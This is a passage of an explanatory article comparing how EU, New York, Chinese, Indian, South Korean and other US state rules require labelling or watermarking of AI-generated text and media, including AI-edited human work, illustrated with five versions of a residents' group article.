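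Providers who sign the code must also put an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, PPC Land reports. That is roughly 150 English words, so someone who asks a model to rewrite a whole article one short paragraph at a time might receive no watermark. Plain text copied from a chat window cannot carry metadata either. The guidelines' exemption for short outputs is much narrower, so a 100-word paragraph still seems to fall under Article 50(2) itself.

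Signing the code has a practical advantage. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both assessed the code as adequate, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. Authorities will therefore focus on whether signatories follow the code, while other companies must show that their own methods meet the Act's requirements.

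### When the duties began

Generative systems already on the market had a grace period from 2 August to 2 December 2026, but only for marking. The grace period did not delay chatbot notices or deployers' labels. An article drafted in September with an older system may therefore lawfully have no mark.

Nobody has to mark or label content retroactively if it dates from before 2 August. The European Commission goes by the date of publication for text on matters of public interest, and by the date of generation for pictures. If the residents' group generated its article in July and published it in September, the labelling rule would apply, but a deepfake generated in July would need no label.

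### The marking rule and the five versions

In version 1 of the residents' article, the model only corrects the grammar of a text a person wrote. This is standard editing, so the provider does not have to mark the result.

Version 2, in which the model rewrites the style and structure, probably needs a mark, although the group could object that all the information and arguments are still its own. A material change of style is enough under the Commission's definition, and a new structure makes it harder to describe the work as polishing. If the model had translated the article into French instead, the provider would not have to mark it, even though none of the original words would remain.

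The provider must mark the model's draft in versions 3 and 4. In version 3 the person supplied notes, but turning notes into a 600-word article creates new text. The provider's duty applies to the output as it leaves the system, so it is the same whether the person then checks the facts and rewrites a third of the draft, as in version 3, or only skims it, as in version 4. Whether the mark survives the rewriting is a technical question.

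In version 5, the provider must mark both the original draft and the substantive rewrite that follows the sign-off. If the model had only corrected the spelling at that stage, the second output would need no mark of its own.

A text that needs no mark may still need a visible label, because Article 50(4), which governs labels, contains no exception for standard editing. The European Commission lists an AI-supported translation among the texts that need no label because a person has reviewed them. This implies that an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest would need one, even though its provider did not have to mark it. Requiring a label on version 1 for corrected grammar would be strange, and a court would probably not regard such a text as "manipulated". But the guidelines do not state this directly, so the group would be safer having a competent person review the corrected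 article before publication and taking editorial responsibility for it.

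## Exemptions for text that a person has reviewed or authored

Article 50(4) of the AI Act exempts a text on matters of public interest from labelling if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. New York's FAIR News Act would instead exempt news content that contains enough human creative work to qualify for copyright, so a text can meet the conditions of either exemption without meeting those of the other.

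### Which texts the EU duty covers

The European Commission treats a text as published if a fairly large, indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. Business letters and articles on a company's internal network do not count. The text must also be meant to convey knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest range from politics and the courts to health and consumer safety, and include any economic, scientific or cultural development that may be a subject of public debate. This list is so broad that few non-fiction articles will fall outside the duty because of their subject.

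The duty also extends beyond news. The Commission's examples include a company's report to investors, a weather service's storm warning on social media and a lifestyle website's comparison of diets for people with a particular disease. AI manipulated only parts of the diet article, and the Commission gives no minimum share of AI text below which a publisher could ignore the rule. The duty does not cover fantasy novels, or product descriptions that make no claims about matters such as health or sustainability. It also does not cover a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user, because nobody publishes it. If a newspaper put the same summary on its website, the summary would need a label or a review.

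### What a reviewer has to do

A publisher can meet the first condition through human review or editorial control. In a human review, one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor, such as an editor-in-chief, has and uses the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. That includes checking the facts and making sure the sources are trustworthy.

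According to the European Commission, a spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval by someone who has not engaged with the content does not exempt AI-generated text from labelling. Having an editorial policy is not enough either. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system writes articles, another AI system reviews and edits them, and a human editor then checks only the grammar. Those articles need a label. So does a self-published, AI-generated book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed.

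The examples that qualify involve quite different kinds of checking. Colleagues peer-review an academic blog, compliance staff review a sustainability report, and a public official approves a safety warning before it goes out. The Commission does not describe how the official checks the warning, and in an emergency the official may have little time to do more than compare it with the available data. The standard for a proper review may therefore depend partly on how urgent the text is.

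The guidelines do not specify how long a review should take or what qualifications a reviewer needs. The phrase "professional judgement" also fits volunteers poorly. In the residents' group, a member who attended the council meeting and read the engineers' report on the water supply would have relevant knowledge, but might be a baker by profession. Rejecting a thorough review by that person would be odd, and an authority probably wouldn't do so, but the wording leaves some doubt. Media companies have an easier time because they can rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards. The Commission suggests that other organisations in particular could use the code of practice to show that their reviews are adequate.

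The guidelines do not require a second person to review the text. The person who prompted the model can apparently review its draft, as long as that person knows the subject and checks the substance. If a second person were required, people who publish on their own could hardly ever use the exemption.

### Who answers for the text

Editorial responsibility can rest with a person, an editorial board or a company, and it covers both review and publication. The European Commission wants the responsible party's identity and contact details to be public and easy to find. A website can put them in its terms and conditions, but an AI label that appears only there would be invalid. The difference makes sense because readers need the label while reading, but need the contact details only if they have a complaint.

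This condition changes very little for an established newspaper, which is already legally responsible for what it prints and usually gives its contact details. It matters more for anonymous websites, which cannot use the exemption even if somebody has carefully checked every article. The residents' group could meet the condition by naming the association, or a role such as the bulletin's editor, with an email address.

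A publisher loses the exemption if someone uses AI to substantively modify, supplement or reformulate a text after editorial sign-off. Correcting a misspelt name at that stage should not affect the exemption. But if a newspaper's software automatically shortens approved stories for its mobile app, each short version needs either its own review or a label, because the editor approved only the long one.

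### The five versions under the EU rule

The writer of version 1 can do the review alone by checking the facts and rereading the text after the model has corrected the grammar. The residents' group then doesn't have to label the text.

In version 2, the model rewrites the style and structure of a person's article. The group needs a label unless someone reviews the rewritten text for substance. The original writer is well placed to do this. The model can introduce errors as it rewrites. For example, if the writer reported that the council "may" raise water charges and the model changes this to "plans to", an accurate article becomes wrong.

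Version 3 needs no label if the person fact-checked the whole article and the group has named a responsible party. The person also rewrote a third of the model's draft, but under those conditions the article would be exempt even if they had left every word alone.

Version 4 needs a label because skimming a draft is a superficial check. Version 5 needs one too, although a person put much more work into it, because the model substantively rewrote the article after sign-off. The group could presumably regain the exemption by reviewing the new text, since under the Act it depends on whether the published text has undergone review.

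The review exemption applies only to text. An AI-generated photograph of the reservoir that counts as a deepfake needs a label even if someone has checked it carefully, though the reviewed article beside it may not need one.

### Accountability instead of origin

Under this rule, a newspaper could publish only model-written articles without labelling them, as long as its editors checked the substance and the company took responsibility. A reporter's own article would need a label if a model had reorganised it and nobody had checked the result. If publishers follow the rule, an unlabelled article may still be AI-written, but in that case somebody competent has checked it and somebody identifiable is responsible for it.

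The best argument for this choice is that false information does the same damage whoever wrote it. A check can catch a wrong figure in human or AI text, and a named publisher gives an injured person someone to hold responsible. The rule also gives publishers a reason to check AI drafts, because checked drafts don't need a label. Russell and colleagues' study of American newspapers supports checking, since it found false claims far more often in AI-generated articles than in human ones, but it does not show how many of those errors a competent reviewer would have caught.

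Some readers want to know where a text came from even if it is accurate. They may want to support human reporting, or may distrust a columnist who uses a model to form the argument. The European Commission writes that telling people about the AI origin of content helps them make informed decisions. The exemption lets publishers omit that information if a person has reviewed the text and the publisher takes editorial responsibility for it.

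The exemption also means that, if publishers use labels only where the law requires them, a label on a health article shows that nobody competent has reviewed it or that nobody accepts responsibility for it. Few publishers would want to admit either, so most will probably review such texts or break the rule. Some may also label reviewed texts, out of caution or openness, and readers could then not tell whether a label meant that a text was unchecked.

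The provider's hidden mark partly makes up for the missing label, because it may survive in a reviewed text, but few newspaper readers will run a tool to detect it. The EU's rule does more to protect the rest from unchecked text than to inform them about authorship.

### What New York's bill would require

New York's bill bases its disclosure rule on authorship, requiring a notice on news that is "substantially" created by AI. Under the final text from the New York State Senate, the notice must appear at the top of the page, image or video, or be spoken at the start of audio. The state's attorney general could issue subpoenas and, without proving harm, ask a court to order a publisher to stop breaking the law. The court could also impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

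Publishers could not avoid the notice by reviewing the text. The original New York State Senate bill, from July 2025, would have required both the notice and human review. Before publication, a worker with the authority to approve, reject or change the content would have had to review anything that AI created "in whole or in material part". The final bill keeps only the notice. Lawmakers dropped the review requirement, a duty to tell staff about AI tools, a ban on using generative AI in ways that led to people losing their jobs, and safeguards for confidential sources.

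The bill also differs from the EU rule in who bears the duty. The New York State Broadcasters Association objects that a local station could be liable for a national or international story from another news organisation, even if the station did not know that AI had helped create it. The bill does seem to allow this, since it regulates content published or accessible in New York and does not require the publisher to know that AI was used. In the EU, a newspaper that only passes on an agency's story is not a deployer of the agency's AI system, so it has no duty to label the story.

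The New York bill covers anything accessible in the state, which on a literal reading includes the open website of a newspaper in Lisbon. The AI Act covers foreign deployers who foresee that people in the EU will use their AI system's output. An international newspaper might therefore have to apply both tests to the same article.

### The human-authorship test

To use the New York bill's copyright exemption, publishers would have to know whether their work could be registered for copyright, though they would not have to register it. They would therefore have to answer a question of federal copyright law to apply a state law about news.

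In March 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that US copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register a picture, naming his AI system as its only author. The court upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. Because the application named no human author, the court did not decide how much a person must contribute to a work made partly by AI for copyright to protect it.

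The Copyright Office addressed that question in a January 2025 report on AI and copyright. It concluded that prompts alone do not make someone the author of the output, at least with current technology, because they do not give enough control over how the model expresses the idea. A person can, however, own the copyright in these human contributions:

- their own work, if they gave it to the model and it is still perceptible in the output
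- a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated material
- creative changes that they made to the output

The US Copyright Office decides case by case whether the human contribution is sufficient. Its guidance, in force since 2023, requires applicants to disclose AI-generated content that is more than minimal and exclude it from their claim, but they can still register the human part. In 2023, the Office registered the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and the arrangement of its words and pictures, but not the individual pictures, which the author had made with an image generator.

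This makes the exemption in New York's bill very wide. Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, quotes the Copyright Office's position that including AI-generated content in a larger copyrightable work does not affect "the availability of copyright protection for the work as a whole". A news story could therefore be eligible for copyright even if a model wrote most of it and a reporter added only a few original paragraphs. Calvert expects the exemption to protect many stories written with some AI help. The bill may require a notice only where there is hardly any human expression.

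Whether a notice is needed can depend on what "the content" means. A newspaper might put an AI-generated summary above a story that a reporter wrote. If the content is the whole page, the reporter's story makes it eligible for copyright and no notice is needed. If the summary counts separately, it probably needs one. The same problem arises when a person creatively arranges twenty machine-written items in a newsletter, because the arrangement may be eligible for copyright even though none of the items is.

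The residents' article shows how the two parts of the New York test would work together:

| Version | Did AI substantially create it? | Is it eligible for copyright? | Is a notice needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model corrects the grammar | No | Yes | No |
| 2. Model rewrites style and structure | Arguable | Probably, if the person's own expression is still recognisable | Probably not |
| 3. Person checks the facts and rewrites a third of the model's draft | Probably | Probably, because of the rewritten third | Probably not |
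| 4. Person only skims the model's draft | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| 5. Model rewrites version 3 after sign-off | Probably | Depends on how much of the person's expression survives | Unclear |

New York and the EU would probably treat versions 3 and 4 alike, but for different reasons. Version 3 qualifies for the EU exemption because of the fact-check and for the New York exemption because of the rewriting. If the person had checked every fact but changed nothing, the article would need no label in the EU but would probably need a notice in New York, because verifying a fact is not authorship. If the person had rewritten a third of the draft in livelier prose but checked nothing, the article would need a label in the EU but probably no notice in New York.

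Qualifying for the New York exemption is therefore a poor indicator that a text is accurate. A publisher could avoid the notice by having someone write a new opening and a few original paragraphs, and leave the model's mistakes in the rest. This is a serious weakness in a bill meant partly to protect readers from false AI content. The exemption would do little for news workers either, since writing a few paragraphs per story would not keep many journalists employed.

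### Is "substantially" too vague?

The bill does not define "substantially", which could also make it unconstitutional, because a US court can strike down a law that is too vague to tell people what it requires. Calvert argues that the bill is open to this challenge and that it leaves the decision largely to the attorney general. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), a commentary from a free-market think tank, says editors would have to guess whether AI transcription, translation or summarisation meets the threshold. It argues that the copyright exemption worsens the problem, because newsrooms would have to answer an unsettled legal question about every article, image and broadcast segment.

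Some of these worries seem exaggerated. If a reporter uses a model to transcribe an interview and then writes the story, the reporter is clearly the author. The exemption also removes many of the borderline cases that the word "substantially" would create, since a story with a good deal of human writing is eligible for copyright whatever the model's share. It is less clear how the exemption applies to texts like versions 2 and 5, where a model has rewritten a person's work and the person's expression may no longer be recognisable. The bill does not direct any agency to publish guidance on these cases. The EU's review test is also vague, but publishers there have the European Commission's examples.

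The bill's supporters do not seem to have answered the vagueness objection directly. The Writers Guild of America East's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026), a press release issued with the sponsors and other supporters, calls the bill "common-sense" and "legally sound". But it describes the threshold in three ways, as content "substantially or wholly generated" by AI, as news "not generated by a human being", and as any use of generative AI to create news content. A story that a reporter wrote a third of would be treated differently under each description, which rather supports the critics.

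R Street also warns that small newsrooms would suffer most. They might label everything or stop using AI to avoid penalties and a possible court order, while national publishers could afford legal advice. R Street cites a 2023 survey in which roughly 70% of journalists said their organisations used generative AI for tasks such as transcribing interviews, drafting headlines and translating. The wide exemption should reduce the burden on papers whose staff still write most of their stories. It would help a small paper less if it publishes model-written council reports with little editing, but the bill is meant to cover those reports.

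### Can the state make a newspaper print the notice?

The First Amendment objection to forced statements, which EFF raised against California's bot bill, also applies to New York's notice. The amendment also protects newspapers' editorial decisions. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. Calvert expects courts to apply strict scrutiny to the New York bill. Few laws survive this test, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a law narrowly designed to serve it.

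The Ethics and Journalism Initiative reports two further objections from Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. He argues that singling out AI forces news organisations to take a position in a public controversy, and he worries that the power to seek court orders could lead to political censorship. The bill's critics also object to the investigations. Calvert points out that even a newsroom whose stories are exempt might have to show the attorney general how its staff wrote them.

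The sponsors mainly reply that readers have a right to transparency. State Senator Patricia Fahy says the bill will protect trust in reporting at a time when it is low, and Assemblymember Nily Rozic argues that lawmakers must ensure transparency as AI changes how news is produced. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild-CWA, a journalists' union, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that voluntary rules are inadequate because newsrooms can ignore them or change them at will. Schleuss is also encouraged by Governor Kathy Hochul's support for labels on AI-generated performers in advertisements. Rottman answers that advertising has less constitutional protection than editorial speech.

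Calvert doubts that the notice would increase trust much. In a Pew Research Center survey reported in February 2026, 57% of Americans had low confidence in journalists to act in the public's interest, and Calvert suspects that much of this distrust predates generative AI. This doubt is reasonable, but readers might still find the information useful.

The state would find it harder to defend the poor match between the bill's aims and its exemption. If the aim is accuracy, the exemption fits poorly because it covers unchecked text with enough human writing but not carefully checked text with too little. If the aim is to protect jobs, the state would have to persuade a court that protecting jobs justifies telling newspapers what to print. A requirement based on human review would fit the aim of accuracy better, but it would give officials even more reason to ask how editors work.

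### The governor's decision

The bill passed the Senate by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). The New York Public Interest Research Group, which supports the bill, listed it in *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026) among 388 bills still awaiting Governor Hochul's decision on 4 November. No public report of a signature or veto had appeared by early December.

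On 20 November, Hochul vetoed a different AI bill, which would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their output might be inaccurate (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). That bill had also passed almost unanimously, so the large majorities for the FAIR News Act do not guarantee that she will sign it. Hochul wrote that the vetoed bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and might be unconstitutional, partly because it covered artistic content that nobody expects to be factual. The FAIR News Act is narrower, but its definition of news media includes entertainment programming, and it regulates the press directly.

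Hochul could also sign the bill on condition that lawmakers agree to amend it. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that she reached such agreements on at least five of the 61 bills she had just decided, and that the legislature is due to pass the changes in 2027. An amendment could define "substantially" or replace the copyright exemption. If Hochul signs on 31 December, the last possible day, the law will take effect on 1 March 2027.

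## Labelling rules in China, India, South Korea and the US states

The labelling laws in China, India, South Korea and several US states do not exempt a work because a person reviewed it or could claim copyright in it. China and South Korea require labels on AI-generated text even if somebody has checked every fact. India, California, Washington and Utah regulate only pictures, sound and video. How these laws treat mixed work depends mostly on how far a model may edit human material before the result counts as artificial, and on whether the person who publishes it has any duty.

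### China

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other agencies, and they cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, according to *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

Companies that supply generative AI services must add both a visible and a hidden label. The visible label can be a line at the start, middle or end of an article, or a spoken notice in a recording. The hidden label is a machine-readable mark in the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated, names the company whose service produced it and gives a reference number. Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025) reports that a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025,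 accompanies the measures and sets out labelling methods.

Users, such as writers who want a draft to rework, can ask for a copy without the visible label. The company may supply one if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, but it must record who received the copy and keep that record for at least six months.

Anyone who posts AI-generated content on a platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The measures also forbid people to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide labels. Platforms sort posts into three groups and add a matching notice:

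- Confirmed: the file's metadata contain a mark of AI origin.
- Possible: the metadata contain no mark, but the user declares that the content is AI-generated.
- Suspected: there is no mark and no declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI.

The groups are based on how strong the evidence of AI use is, not on how much of the work a model did. A blogger who declares that a model rewrote two paragraphs gets the same "possible" notice as one who declares that a model wrote the whole post. Platforms usually can't check these declarations, but it still seems odd to call a post only possibly AI-generated when its author has said that it is.

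Platforms in China do not have to run detectors on everything people post. A senior official at the regulator said that this keeps costs manageable and that the system combines users' declarations with identification by platforms, according to the summary in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. If a user pastes in text from a chatbot and doesn't declare it, the platform may well not label it.

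The measures contain no exemption for light editing. They cover content that AI has generated or synthesised, so a writer could argue that they do not apply to a text in which AI only corrected the commas. But the duty to add a hidden label comes from China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis", its legal term for generative technology. Article 16 of those rules covers content "generated or edited" with a company's service, as Conventus Law notes. Read literally, the article would require a company to mark a file even if its model only fixed the spelling.

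The duty to add a visible label is somewhat narrower. Article 17 of the deep-synthesis rules applies it to services that might confuse or mislead the public, including those that write like a human, imitate a voice or swap a face, and others that can generate or significantly change content. The test is what a service can do, whereas the European Commission looks at what the model did to each text. A Chinese chatbot that can write whole articles may therefore have to label an article it has only proofread.

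If the residents' group posted its article on a Chinese platform, it would probably have to declare versions 2 to 5. The fact-check in version 3 would make no difference. It is unclear whether the group would have to declare version 1, with its corrected grammar, but doing so would be safer.

### India

India's labelling rules amend its information technology rules for intermediaries, which are companies that host or transmit other people's material. Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* reports that the government issued the amendment in February 2026 and gave companies ten days to comply. The duties fall mainly on intermediaries, according to LatestLaws' *Rules to regulate AI-generated content notified*.

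In India, an intermediary that offers a tool for making synthetic content must label the output prominently and embed lasting metadata in it. Social media platforms with at least five million registered users in India must also ask people who post to declare synthetic content, use technical measures to check those declarations, and label any content found to be synthetic. India therefore requires more checking by large platforms than China does.

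India's rules apply to "synthetically generated information". The definition has two main conditions, according to Mondaq's *Update overview of the IT Intermediary Amendment Rules 2026*. Audio-visual material must be created or altered by computer so that it appears real, authentic or true, and it must depict an individual or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from a real one. AI-generated text falls outside the definition, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, though platforms' existing duties on unlawful text still apply.

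India's rule tests for likely deception, but it covers only individuals and events, while the EU's definition of a deepfake also includes objects and places. An AI-generated picture that makes a sofa look better than it is could need a label in the EU but probably not in India, because a sofa is neither an individual nor an event. The residents' AI-generated photograph of a dried-up reservoir is harder to classify, because a reservoir is a place but a regulator could reasonably treat a drought as an event.

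The definition excludes "routine or good-faith" editing. Freshfields gives formatting, technical corrections, colour adjustment, transcription and compression as examples. Such editing is excluded only if it does not "materially distort or misrepresent" the original. Other exclusions cover preparing documents and making material more accessible. Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* also lists translation as exempt.

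The words "good-faith" make the editor's motive relevant, whereas the EU's deepfake test does not. Suppose one resident brightens a photograph of the reservoir to make it clearer, and another does the same to make the banks look parched. Only the first acts in good faith, yet the two files could be identical. The second resident might also reply that adjusting brightness is routine. A platform that has only the file cannot determine the editor's motive, so in practice it will probably have to judge whether the picture misrepresents the scene.

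India's draft rules of October 2025 would have treated edited work much more strictly. They defined synthetic information as anything a computer had created or modified so that it reasonably appeared authentic or true, with no exclusion for editing. They would also have required a visible label covering at least 10% of a picture, or a spoken label during the first 10% of a recording. A wedding portrait with AI-smoothed skin might have needed a label over a tenth of its surface. The final rules dropped the 10% requirements and require only a prominent label. This change and the editing exclusion make the rules far easier to apply to mixed work, though companies now have to decide what counts as prominent.

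### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its labelling duties apply to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. The law firm Shin & Kim calls these businesses AI developers and deployers, but in Korean usage "deployer" does not cover everyone who uses AI at work. A film studio or newspaper that uses someone else's model as a tool is ordinarily a user, with no labelling duty under the act.

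The act covers text, pictures, sound and video. A business must indicate that a generative system's output comes from AI. If the output is sound, an image or video that is hard to distinguish from reality, the business must label it so that users clearly recognise it as AI-generated. For artistic works, it can place this label where it does not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

The government's guidance also distinguishes between output that stays inside a service and output that leaves it. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that companies have more freedom over how they label the first kind. A chatbot, for example, might show an on-screen notice. When a user downloads or shares the output, the company can use a machine-readable mark if it also tells the user at least once that the content is AI-generated. Realistic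 fakes still need the clear label. The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* explains that the Ministry of Science and ICT organised the guidance by actual types of service because companies had found the law and its decree hard to apply on their own.

The act sets no minimum share of AI work and has no general exclusion for editing. Its duty covers the "output" of a generative system, which could include a person's text after a model has corrected its grammar. The act places no duty on an ordinary user who publishes the output, so what a person does to it afterwards matters much less than in China or the EU. In South Korea, the residents' group would not have to label any of its five versions, but the company whose model it used would have to indicate AI involvement in versions 2 to 5 and perhaps in version 1.

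Companies have time to work out these cases because the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. The exception is serious harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. The earliest the deferral could end is January 2027. After that, a company that fails to label generative AI could be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,400), according to PYMNTS.

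### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its AI Transparency Act, Senate Bill 942 (SB 942), in 2024. An earlier draft, the California Legislature's *CA SB942*, would have required a tool to show "the extent to which" a company's AI had created a text, image, video or recording, "in whole or in part". The final act dropped this unusual attempt to measure the model's share of a mixed work. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that the act covers systems that generate text but imposes duties only for images, video and audio.

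When the act began to apply on 2 August 2026, it bound only companies whose generative systems had more than a million monthly users. They had to provide a free detection tool, offer users an optional visible label, and put a hidden mark in content that their systems created. The wording left some doubt about whether a photograph taken by a person and altered by a model needed the hidden mark, because the optional label covered content "created or altered" by AI while the hidden mark covered only content "created" by it.

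Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, a substantial revision of the act, on 30 September, and it took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the act now binds companies of any size if the public in California can use their generative systems. The new text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires a hidden mark in content that a system has "created or altered, except by minor modification", so the act now clearly covers human work that AI has edited.

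The mark must also record whether the system created the content or altered it, which the EU's marking rule does not require. A photograph with a new sky would therefore carry a different record from a picture generated from a prompt. However, the record does not have to identify what changed, so a photograph with a new sky and one with a new face could carry the same record.

SB 1000 also removed the optional visible label. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) quotes the bill's author, who argued that visible labels send a "binary signal", making unlabelled content appear authentic and labelled content suspect, whether or not they are. This argument is strongest for mixed work, where a plain "AI" label could make people distrust an accurate photograph because of a small change. The drawback is that viewers now have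 to look for the information unless a platform shows it.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an amendment also known as AB 853, is meant to solve that problem. From 2027 it requires large platforms to detect provenance records in the files they distribute and let users inspect those records. From 2028 it requires makers of cameras and other recording devices to offer a way to mark authentic recordings. Legislators revised the platform duties again in August 2026 through AB 2713, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). The governor's office was probably referring to that bill when it announced new protections on 30 September that ban deleting digital watermarks and allow access to metadata (*California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

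The act defines a minor modification by a closed list:

- changes to brightness, contrast or colour
- sharpening and saturating
- resizing, scaling and cropping
- converting the file format
- removing noise

A company can apply California's list automatically without judging what a picture means, which makes it more predictable than the European Commission's test, but it also produces some strange results. A generative system that removes red-eye or blurs a bystander's face would have to mark the photograph under California's rules, because neither edit is on the list, while the EU requires no mark for either. Cropping is on the list, so it needs no mark even if it removes a person whose presence would change how viewers understand the scene. An extreme colour change that alters the message would probably need no mark in California either, although the EU requires one.

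Until 2029, California exempts systems designed mainly to help disabled people. This protects someone who speaks through a synthetic voice, as the EU's guidelines do, but the exemption depends on what the system was designed for, while the EU considers how a person uses it.

### Washington and Utah

Utah's provenance law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and Washington's on 1 February. Both require companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden information about AI use in images, video and audio. California had the same user threshold before SB 1000. Utah's law also requires large online platforms to let users inspect provenance records and, from 2028, requires makers of cameras and other recording devices to put a hidden mark in what they record.

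The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026) applies to content that a system has "created or materially altered". A material alteration is "a significant change that substantially alters the data in content". Minor modifications that leave the perceived content and meaning largely unchanged do not count. Washington's examples of minor modifications resemble California's list but add resampling and "applying filters". The word "include" introduces the examples, which suggests that other small edits could also count as minor, so removing red-eye probably needs no mark in Washington.

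The definition considers both how much the data changes and how much the meaning changes, and these two tests can conflict. If the residents' group used AI to lower the waterline in its photograph of the reservoir, the edit would completely change the meaning but might replace only a narrow strip of pixels. The wording lets a company argue that this does not "substantially" alter the data, though a court might reject that argument because it would exempt some of the most deceptive edits. The law also gives filters as an example of a minor modification. A filter that warms the colours is plainly minor, but one that reshapes a face could significantly change what viewers perceive.

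Only Washington's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the law does not apply to business-to-business uses of generative systems. A company that supplies an image generator only to advertising agencies may therefore not have to mark the images it generates, even if millions of people see them.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026) requires a hidden disclosure in content "created or substantially modified" by generative AI. It does not define "substantially modified" or list any exempt edits. Companies that also operate in Washington will probably follow the Washington definition in both states, but Utah's consumer protection authority does not have to accept it. The authority can fine violators up to $2,500 for each violation.

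Utah's rule on the disclosure's contents has another weakness. Besides the date and time, the company must give either "the name of the capture device manufacturer" or a digital signature that can prove whether AI created or substantially altered the content. The first option suits a camera but not an image generator. Read literally, it might let a company name the maker of the camera that took the original photograph without disclosing the AI editing. This looks like a drafting mistake, since it would defeat the purpose of the disclosure.

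The same Utah law contains a better model for mixed work, though only for some state websites. The state's chief information officer must set standards for a provenance record where misleading media could harm residents who use a state agency's online services. The record must list the tool or type of tool used, the date and any identifiers of earlier versions, so someone could trace a picture through several rounds of editing.

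None of these state provenance laws would apply to the residents' article in any version, because it is text.

### Synthetic performers in advertisements

New York's law on advertisements requires disclosure when the audience sees an invented person, or "synthetic performer". Governor Hochul signed it on 11 December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). A business that produces or creates an advertisement for property or services must make the disclosure only if it actually knows that the advertisement contains a synthetic performer. Newspapers, broadcasters and other media that only carry the advertisement have no duty to disclose. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

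The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset "created, reproduced, or modified" with generative AI or another algorithm. The asset must be intended to give the impression of a human performance by someone "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". The law exempts audio advertisements, AI that only translates a human performer's words, and advertisements for films, games and similar works if the advertisement uses the synthetic performer in the same way as the work does.

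This threshold excludes most of what AI might contribute to an advertisement. As long as recognisable actors appear on screen, a model could write the script, compose the music and generate the background without triggering the notice. Smoothing an actor's skin would not trigger it either. But the word "modified" suggests that the advertiser would need a notice if it altered an actor's face so much that nobody could identify the person. It may also need one if an actor's recorded movements drive an invented face, even though a human gave the performance.

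A convincing copy of a famous actor falls outside the definition because viewers can recognise the person. This is not necessarily a gap, since New York has separate laws on the use of people's likenesses. However, a missing notice does not show that a human performed. Neumann (2026) also warns in *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law* that several provisions remain open to interpretation.

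California now has a similar law, SB 1050, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 (Governor's office, *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers*, 2026). Wiley describes it as applying when an advertisement "prominently includes" a synthetic performer, which suggests that an AI-generated passer-by in the background might not require a notice. New York's law has no such limit. The California law should take effect on 1 January 2027 if it follows the state's usual timetable.

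### The thresholds compared

| Law | Who must act | Media covered | What triggers the duty | Edited human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users who post | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | AI generated or synthesised the content; hidden labels also cover edited content | No exemption for light editing |
| India's 2026 amendment | AI tools and platforms; users of large platforms must declare | Images, audio, video | Content looks real and depicts a person or event as if genuine | Exempt if routine or in good faith and not materially misleading |
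| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that supply AI products or services | Text, images, audio, video | Output comes from generative AI; stricter labels if it is hard to tell from reality | No general exemption, but ordinary users have no duty |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Companies that make publicly available generative systems; large platforms from 2027; makers of recording devices from 2028 | Images, audio, video | AI created or altered the content | Exempt only if the edit is on a closed list |
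| Washington's HB 1170 | Makers of systems with over 1 million monthly users | Images, audio, video | AI created or "materially altered" the content | Minor modifications exempt; the list is apparently open |
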